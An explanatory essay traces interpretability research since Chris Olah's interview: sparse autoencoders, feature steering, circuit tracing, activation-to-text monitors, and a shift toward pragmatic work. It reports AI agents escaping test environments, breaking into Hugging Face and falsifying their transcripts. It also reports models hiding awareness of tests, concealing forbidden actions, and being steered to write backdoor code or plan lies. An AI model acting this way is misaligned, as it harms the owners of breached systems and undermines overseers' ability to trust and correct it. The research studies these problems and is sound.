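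Olah said that scaling up took "a lot of GPUs". It also took scaling laws, which are formulas that predict how results improve with more computing power. His colleague Tom Henighan, who had worked on the original scaling laws for language models, wanted to know whether interpretability had them too. The team found that it did. The autoencoder's loss fell roughly as a power law as computing power increased, and the team could work out how to divide that computing power between more features and longer training. Templeton and colleagues pointed out that this loss is only a proxy for their goal of finding interpretable features.

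Many of the features were far more abstract than those in the one-layer model. A Golden Gate Bridge feature fired on descriptions of the bridge in Japanese, Russian and Greek, and on photographs of it, although the team had trained the autoencoder only on text. When they held the feature at ten times its highest observed activation, Claude identified itself as the bridge. For 82 percent of the features they checked, no neuron in any earlier layer had a correlation above 0.3 with the feature, so the autoencoder was not just recovering individual neurons.

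### Insecure code, hidden cameras and lies

Forcing a feature on or off to change a model's output is called steering. One feature in Claude responded to security vulnerabilities in code. Steering this feature to five times its maximum activation made Claude write a program that reserved one byte too few for a piece of text, a bug known as a buffer overflow, and never released the memory. Olah said the same feature responded to images of people clicking past a browser's security warning.

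A separate feature responded to backdoors, hidden ways into a computer system. When this feature was forced on, Claude wrote code that opened a port and sent the user's input to it, and named a variable "socket_backdoor". The images that activated the feature showed hidden cameras, hidden audio recorders and jewelry concealing a USB drive. Olah was "kind of delighted" by the cameras, which he described as the physical version of a backdoor.

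He also told Fridman about a feature that fires when people lie, and said that forcing that feature on makes Claude start lying. In an example from the paper, the team gave Claude a scratchpad to think in and forced on a feature for secrecy. Claude then used the scratchpad to plan a lie to the user. Steering could also make Claude more honest. When asked to forget a word, Claude normally says that it has, though it can't while the word is still in the conversation. The team noticed that a feature for inner conflict was active just before this false reply. When they raised the feature to twice its maximum, Claude repeated the word and explained that it could not forget it. A feature for honesty had the same effect.

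The deception features respond to text about deception, which leaves them a long way from a lie detector. A lie detector would have to respond when Claude lies, but not when it summarizes a novel about a liar. Templeton and colleagues distinguished between knowing about lies, being able to lie, and actually lying. They wrote that their work "does not show that any features are actually useful for safety."

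Steering at several times a feature's normal maximum is also weak evidence of what the feature does in ordinary use. Switching off features that are already active is a better test. The team gave Claude a sentence about the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball and measured which features made it more likely to answer "Sacramento" than "Albany". The top five represented Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Lakers. On a question about his team's biggest rival, the California feature had little effect. These look like real intermediate steps, but the team admitted they had somewhat cherry-picked the example. On some other prompts they found mainly features of the input or the output.

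### Was it validation?

Olah told Fridman that the success of sparse autoencoders seemed like "some non-trivial validation of linear representations and superposition". He argued that interpretable features appeared even though nobody could be sure beforehand that they would. How strongly this supports the two hypotheses depends on whether such features would have appeared even if the hypotheses were false.

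Bricken and colleagues had checked this by shuffling the weights of their one-layer model and training an autoencoder on the result. It found many features for single tokens, and the team couldn't make much sense of the others. Heap, Lawson and colleagues repeated the test on models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025). They had a language model describe each feature and then judge, from the description, whether the words marked in a text were the ones that activate it. Features from random networks scored clearly lower than features from trained networks in the smallest models, but about the same in the largest.

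Heap and colleagues suggest that readable features may come from language itself, because its concepts are already sparse and a random network may preserve that structure. If so, these features can appear in a network that has learned nothing, and their existence alone is weak evidence that training produces superposition.

But the features from random networks mostly fired on one or a few tokens, and unlike those from trained networks, they did not become more complex in deeper layers. Claude's backdoor feature is therefore better evidence than the readability scores, because a network with random weights would not be expected to connect a hidden camera with a few lines of code.

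The number of features is not strong evidence either, because researchers choose the size of the dictionary. The smallest Claude dictionary had one San Francisco feature, and the largest had eleven. The penalty can also favor merging concepts. If two perpendicular features are often active together at strength 1, the penalty is 2λ for separate entries but only √2λ, or about 1.41λ, for one entry that represents the combination. A dictionary can therefore contain an entry for a common combination that the model represents as two separate features.

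Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested sparse autoencoders on artificial data whose true features were known. The data had 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time and some much more common than others. Four modern autoencoder designs each explained about 71 percent of the variance, but three of them found only 7 to 9 percent of the true features, almost all of them the most common ones. The fourth, TopK, which keeps a fixed number of the strongest features for each input, found 43 percent.

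This was a hard test, because with 20 active features in 100 dimensions, the typical noise from overlap is about √(20/100), or 0.45. Recovery was still possible in principle, since TopK found 99.9 percent of the features when all were equally common. The experiment is stronger evidence against the autoencoders than against superposition, which was built into the data. It also shows that a figure like the 65 percent of variance explained in Claude is weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the true features.

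Korznikov and colleagues tested autoencoders on real language models with some parts restricted to random values. One version kept every feature's direction at a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to a random starting point, which is within about 37 degrees. The restricted autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for normal ones, and 0.73 on a test of editing specific facts, against 0.72. These results undercut the standard scores, including one for causal effects, but they do not show that the features were random. In the version that limited directions, the encoder could still learn when each feature should fire, and a direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a learned component 0.6 times its total length.

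On balance, the evidence supports Olah's claim more strongly for linear representations than for superposition. Adding a feature's direction to Claude's activations changed its behavior in ways the team could predict from the inputs that activated the feature, even though the autoencoder wasn't trained on those effects. For superposition, the autoencoders produced a plausible unfolding of the network but didn't prove it was the right one.

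### What gets lost, and what simpler methods can do

If the features fully described a layer, replacing the layer's activations with the reconstruction would leave the model working as before. Bricken and colleagues tried this with their dictionary of 4,096 features, and it did 21 percent as much damage as deleting the whole layer of neurons. With their largest dictionary, it did 5.5 percent as much. But deletion is a very low standard, and the team warned that explaining each further bit of performance would probably take more and more features. In Claude, the reconstruction missed up to 35 percent of the variance. Templeton and colleagues thought that shrinkage significantly harmed performance, regardless of how many features the autoencoder had learned.

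Losses of this kind matter less if the features are still useful, and in 2025 several groups tested whether they were. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team tried to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including prompts unlike those in the training data. Autoencoder features did worse than linear probes. A linear probe is a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of the model's activations, with the weights fitted to labeled examples. It works on the activations directly, so it can use information that an autoencoder discards. The team concluded that probes took little compute and worked very well, and it made fundamental research on autoencoders a lower priority.

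Defenders of autoencoders can reply, as Templeton and colleagues argued in 2024, that a probe finds only what somebody has thought to label. Templeton's team noted that they might never have thought to look for inner conflict in the forgetting example. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) included tasks where this advantage should have helped, such as spotting misleading correlations and bad labels in datasets. Autoencoders looked promising at first, but simple methods gave similar results. The researchers wrote in a blog post, *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, that they were repeatedly "initially tricked by promising results" until they looked hard for a strong alternative. They had wanted autoencoders to do better, and they still found the technique exciting and did not rule out other uses.

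Wu and colleagues (2025) found in *AxBench* that simple baselines also outperformed sparse autoencoders at steering, which had seemed the more impressive demonstration. Their benchmark tests whether a method can bring a chosen concept into a model's response to an instruction. Templeton and colleagues had reported the opposite a year earlier. When they built steering directions from the same few examples they had used to find a feature, most of those directions failed to change Claude's behavior as intended, even where the feature succeeded. However, they compared the methods using only a handful of examples, and said it remained to be seen whether the features' advantage would matter in practice.

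Bad feature labels may be one reason for the poor results. A label normally describes the text that activates a feature, which may differ from the text the feature makes a model write. Olah told Fridman that Claude's feature labels are often true but too general.

In *Steering LLMs?*, the most recent defense of the method, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) improved both the choice of features and their labels. Autoencoders then came close to the benchmark's reference score for LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains only a small set of added weights. Even on their own, the interpretability-based parts of the procedure selected features that were surprisingly good at causing what their labels described. Jørgensen and Hansen call this a partial rebuttal. The full procedure relies on supervision to select and label features, which gives up some of the advantage Olah stressed, that nobody needs to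 say in advance what to look for.

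## What did Olah say was still missing, and what has happened since?

Even a complete list of features would not have been enough for Olah. When Fridman asked him about exciting next directions, he said he wanted to use features to understand the computation of models, which he called "the ultimate goal of this." He also worried about features that no tool can find, the gap between single features and the behavior of a whole model, and letting AI systems do the interpreting.

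### From features to computation

Olah could read the car circuit in InceptionV1 directly from the weights because its neurons had clear meanings. When features are spread across many neurons, researchers have to calculate the connections between them, and some of those connections are spurious. Olah said on the podcast that he and his colleagues call these interference weights. They arise only because features overlap, and they have no counterpart in the "upstairs model", the larger, sparser network he imagined behind the real one.

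The three features in a plane, 120 degrees apart, show how this happens. Suppose a later neuron's input weights point in the direction of feature 1, and the neuron depends only on that feature in the upstairs model. Its calculated weight from feature 1 is 1, but its calculated weights from features 2 and 3 are each the cosine of 120 degrees, or −½. A researcher would wrongly conclude that features 2 and 3 exist partly to inhibit this neuron.

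With more dimensions, each error is smaller, but there are also many more errors. In 500 dimensions, two random directions typically overlap by about 1/√500, or 0.045. But among 100,000 features, about 80 will overlap with any given one by more than 0.15 by chance. A real connection of strength 0.15 would be hard to distinguish from these chance overlaps.

Anthropic's main attempt at the problem since the interview is circuit tracing, which deals with one prompt at a time. A feature that is inactive on the prompt contributes nothing, so most of the spurious connections disappear. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), which Olah co-wrote, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight commercial model.

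They first trained a cross-layer transcoder to stand in for the model's neurons. It imitates the computation that the neurons perform, unlike a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites the activations at one point in a model. The transcoder had 30 million features across all layers. Because it was an imperfect copy, the team added error nodes for each prompt to hold whatever the features failed to reproduce. They also reused the original model's attention patterns, which determine how information moves between tokens, and treated them as fixed.

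The team could then calculate how much each active feature contributed to each later one. The result is an attribution graph, with features as its nodes and their contributions as its edges. A full graph is too big to read, so the team removed the parts that hardly affected the output and manually grouped features with related meanings.

In one case, Claude had to complete "the capital of the state containing Dallas is". It answered "Austin", which it could have reached by first working out the state or by remembering a similar sentence. The graph contained both a shortcut and a two-step route. In the two-step route, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to make "Austin" a more likely answer.

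The graph describes the stand-in, so the team checked it against Claude itself. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but had little effect on the features for saying a capital, and Claude named other state capitals. When the team replaced the Texas features with California features taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, Claude answered Sacramento. This is hard to explain unless Claude was using the state as an intermediate step.

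In a second case, the first line of a rhyming couplet ended in "grab it" and Claude ended the next line with "rabbit". The team wanted to know when Claude chose the word. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before Claude had written any of the second line. Suppressing them there changed the ending, but suppressing them at other tokens had no effect. However, the team found features for planned words in only about half of the poems it studied.

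Lindsey and colleagues estimated that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases are successes, and even those capture only a small fraction of what the model was doing. Some of the checks are also weaker than they look, because the intervention method holds features at set values up to a chosen layer, which forces what happens before that layer to agree with the graph's direct effects. The team therefore gave most weight to changes in Claude's output, such as its answering Sacramento.

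Researchers have used circuit tracing to recover real computations from a commercial language model, which was still mostly a hope when Olah spoke to Fridman. The method hasn't produced anything like the complete program he compared to source code.

### Dark matter

Olah compared sparse autoencoders to telescopes. Better telescopes reveal smaller and smaller stars, but he thought researchers were "only still seeing a very small fraction of the stars." He called the rest a kind of dark matter, in the old sense of matter that astronomers couldn't explain. Some of it might be impossible to observe with any feasible amount of computing power, and he said he thought a lot about what that would mean for safety.

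Rare features are especially easy to miss. If a feature has strength 1 and is active on a fraction p of tokens, leaving it out adds at most p to an autoencoder's average squared error. That maximum is 10,000 times smaller for a feature active on one token in a million than for one active on one token in a hundred, so training favors common features. Most of the autoencoders that Korznikov and colleagues tested on artificial data showed this bias. If a model had a feature for deceiving its developers that was active on only a handful of tokens, an autoencoder could miss it with barely any increase in error.

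Researchers on Google DeepMind's interpretability team had the same difficulty. They spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and found designs with lower error. But in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025), they could not say what a lower but nonzero error meant, or how low it would have to be. They thought they would have progressed much faster if they had measured success on practical tasks.

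Estimates of how much is still unexplained vary widely because they measure different things. Cammarata counts very few unexplained neurons, while Jacob Hilton thinks nearly everything inside the best models is unexplained. The error nodes in attribution graphs are more useful than these estimates because they show where the explanation of a particular computation is incomplete, although nobody can interpret what the nodes contain.

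### From veins to organs

Most questions people have about a model concern its behavior as a whole. Olah saw an advantage in starting with tiny parts, because claims about them are easier to check, but they are far removed from the questions he cared about most. Fridman read him a passage on this problem, in which Olah had compared studying circuits to studying small veins and asked whether a neural network has anything like a heart or a respiratory system.

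Olah said that mechanistic interpretability, if it succeeds, will be a microbiology of neural networks, "but we want something more like anatomy." Other sciences work at several levels. Biologists study proteins, cells, tissues, organs and ecosystems, and physicists can get from single particles to thermodynamics. Olah thought superposition was a large part of the reason researchers could not study that larger structure directly in neural networks. They would first have to break the network into the right small parts and see how these connect.

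The best candidate for an organ so far came in July 2026, and researchers found it more directly. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) starts from a distinction in neuroscience between brain activity that people don't notice, such as adjusting posture and breathing, and the small part that they can describe, control and reason with. According to global workspace theory, the brain shares this small part with many of its other processes.

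Anthropic's researchers reported a similar division inside language models. At any moment, a model holds a small, changing set of unspoken words that name the concepts it is reasoning with. These words don't simply repeat the prompt or predict the next token. In the Dallas example, "Texas" would be one of them. The model can report these words, call them up on request, use them in intermediate steps it doesn't write out, and pass them to many later computations. The team called this part of the model's activity the J-space, after the Jacobian lens, the tool they used to find it.

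A Jacobian is a table of rates of change. Here it records how much each number later in the network would change if one number at the chosen layer changed slightly. The table differs from one token position to the next, so the lens uses the average over a large number N of them:

J = (J₁ + J₂ + … + J_N)/N

Multiplying a layer's activations by J estimates which words they generally make the model more likely to say, and the lens lists those words. Averaging matters because a single table reflects the quirks of one context.

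Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, found that some positions contribute very noisy gradients, which can corrupt the average. Their improved lens sorts activations into clusters, calculates a table for each cluster, and learns how to weight them. In practice, the weights mostly throw out the bad clusters. It was more reliable at revealing the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning, though they asked readers to treat the result like preliminary findings at a lab meeting.

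The workspace resembles an organ because many different computations use it. Finding it also weakens Olah's argument that the small parts have to be understood first, because the lens works directly on activations and needs no dictionary of features. But he wanted an account of the large structures to build on an account of the small ones, and a lens that reads out words doesn't explain how the weights create the workspace. The lens also favors concepts that the model is ready to put into words, which may leave out much of what matters.

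Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, neuroscientists who helped develop the workspace theory of the brain, corresponded with Anthropic's Jack Lindsey during the research. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), they say the report changed partly in response to their questions. Anthropic's claim is about what the workspace does, and a similarity of function does not by itself settle whether Claude has a conscious workspace.

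### Letting AI interpret AI

Olah's team had millions of features to label in 2024, and Claude was already doing much of the labeling. Olah found automated interpretability exciting but was "a little suspicious" of it. His suspicion was partly a matter of taste, because he wanted humans to understand neural networks. He compared himself to mathematicians who don't think a computer's proof counts.

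His other reason came from a lecture on computer security, "Reflections on Trusting Trust". A compiler with hidden malware can insert the same malware into the next compiler it builds, even when the source code looks clean. Similarly, anyone who uses a neural network to verify that neural networks are safe has to trust the kind of system they are checking. Olah did not think this was a big concern yet, and he admitted that he might be rationalizing his taste.

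Since then, Anthropic's researchers have gone much further with the approach that made him uneasy. In December 2025, they announced activation oracles on the Transformer Circuits Thread. These are language models trained to answer plain-language questions about their own activations. They are convenient, but someone still has to think of the right questions to ask.

Natural language autoencoders do without the question. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, start with two copies of the model under study. One copy, the verbalizer, turns an activation vector x into a written description. The other, the reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to produce the original vector:

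x → description → x̂

Reinforcement learning adjusts both copies to make x̂ as close to x as possible. The information has to pass through a piece of text, rather than through a short list of active features as in a sparse autoencoder.

The training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true or even readable. The reconstructor only needs text from which it can recover the vector. In principle, the two copies could come to use phrases as a private code, or the verbalizer could add plausible details that barely affect the reconstruction. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* similarly objects that the verbalizer can hallucinate the thoughts it is supposed to monitor, and that nobody can trace which part of an activation led to which part of the description.

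There is nonetheless considerable evidence that the descriptions are useful. Across three Claude models, they became more informative as training went on. For example, they revealed a user's gender or occupation when the model could infer it from context. During the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, they showed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues confirmed their case studies with other methods. In another test, AI agents investigated a model that researchers had deliberately misaligned. Agents with access to the descriptions outperformed the baselines and could succeed even without seeing the model's training data.

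These tests measure how much the descriptions help, not how often they are wrong. Descriptions can be informative on average even when the one detail an investigator cares about is made up. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reported in December that tools for translating activations into text now underlie monitors that Anthropic runs in production. His team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defense.

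Olah's comparison fits natural language autoencoders uncomfortably well, because the interpreter starts as a copy of the model it interprets. Checking its descriptions with independent methods works for a few case studies, but becomes much harder when a monitor produces more text than people can check.

### Two teams change course

By then, the two best-known corporate interpretability teams had moved away from the full reverse-engineering that Olah described to Fridman. The first was Google DeepMind's, where Nanda and colleagues announced in December 2025 that they had given up that goal and would work on whatever seemed most likely to help advanced AI go well. They called this "pragmatic interpretability" and conceded that much of it was not mechanistic interpretability in the classic sense.

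In their leading example, from Anthropic, a very incomplete understanding of a model was enough to repair an important test. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of misaligned behavior in testing had fallen to zero, largely because the model had become better at noticing tests. Lindsey's team found a direction in its activations that corresponded to this awareness and subtracted it, and the rate rose to about 8 percent.

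Nanda and colleagues also pointed to disappointing results with sparse autoencoders. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) quotes them as saying that most existing techniques "struggle on today's important behaviours", which involve large models acting in complex environments over long chains of reasoning. They thought near-complete reverse-engineering seemed far out of reach, though they did not rule it out or ask everyone to stop. Nanda had been blunter in an interview with 80,000 Hours, whose host, Robert Wiblin, reported that the most ambitious vision of the field was "probably dead".

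Anthropic's team followed a year later. In the update of December 3, 2026, Lindsey wrote that the team had historically focused mainly on understanding networks fully by breaking them into interpretable parts, but that over the past year it had shifted toward work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. This was partly because a complete account of a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, but Lindsey also gave reasons more related to urgency.

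Reading a model's written reasoning may become less useful. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. AI systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and people investigating such incidents need to know what the model was "thinking" when it acted.

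An incident at OpenAI in July 2026 shows how far they are from having that information. AI agents working on a cybersecurity benchmark escaped their test environments and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Outside investigators from METR and Redwood Research relied mainly on about 1,300 transcripts of what the agents had written, and METR's 91-page report does not contain the word "activation". As Henry recounts, the agents had researched how to falsify these transcripts, and METR found successful small-scale tampering in about 7 percent of those it evaluated.

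Anthropic's new program keeps some of Olah's agenda. It includes basic research on how models think and generalize, and Lindsey wants to describe model cognition "at different levels of abstraction", which is close to what Olah asked for when he talked about organs. But working in the order Olah expected, starting with the small parts, is no longer the main priority.

Some researchers think the change is a mistake. One commenter on the DeepMind post argued that important discoveries usually come from open-ended curiosity, and that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted what their theories would be good for. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that once researchers judge a project by its score on a practical task, they pursue the score at the expense of understanding. Other commenters welcomed the change. One longtime skeptic thought the outcome had been foreseeable and blamed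 a culture of "genius worship" around Olah for how long the old approach had dominated.

Cammarata now makes the most optimistic case for full reverse-engineering. He wants to return to examining neurons and circuits directly, but with experiments "at agentic scale", meaning that AI agents would do much of the work, as they did for Tigges and colleagues. A single model has so many neurons that it is hard to see how anyone could explain them all without AI agents. Even the program closest to Olah's original one therefore depends on AI interpreters, which Olah hesitated to trust.
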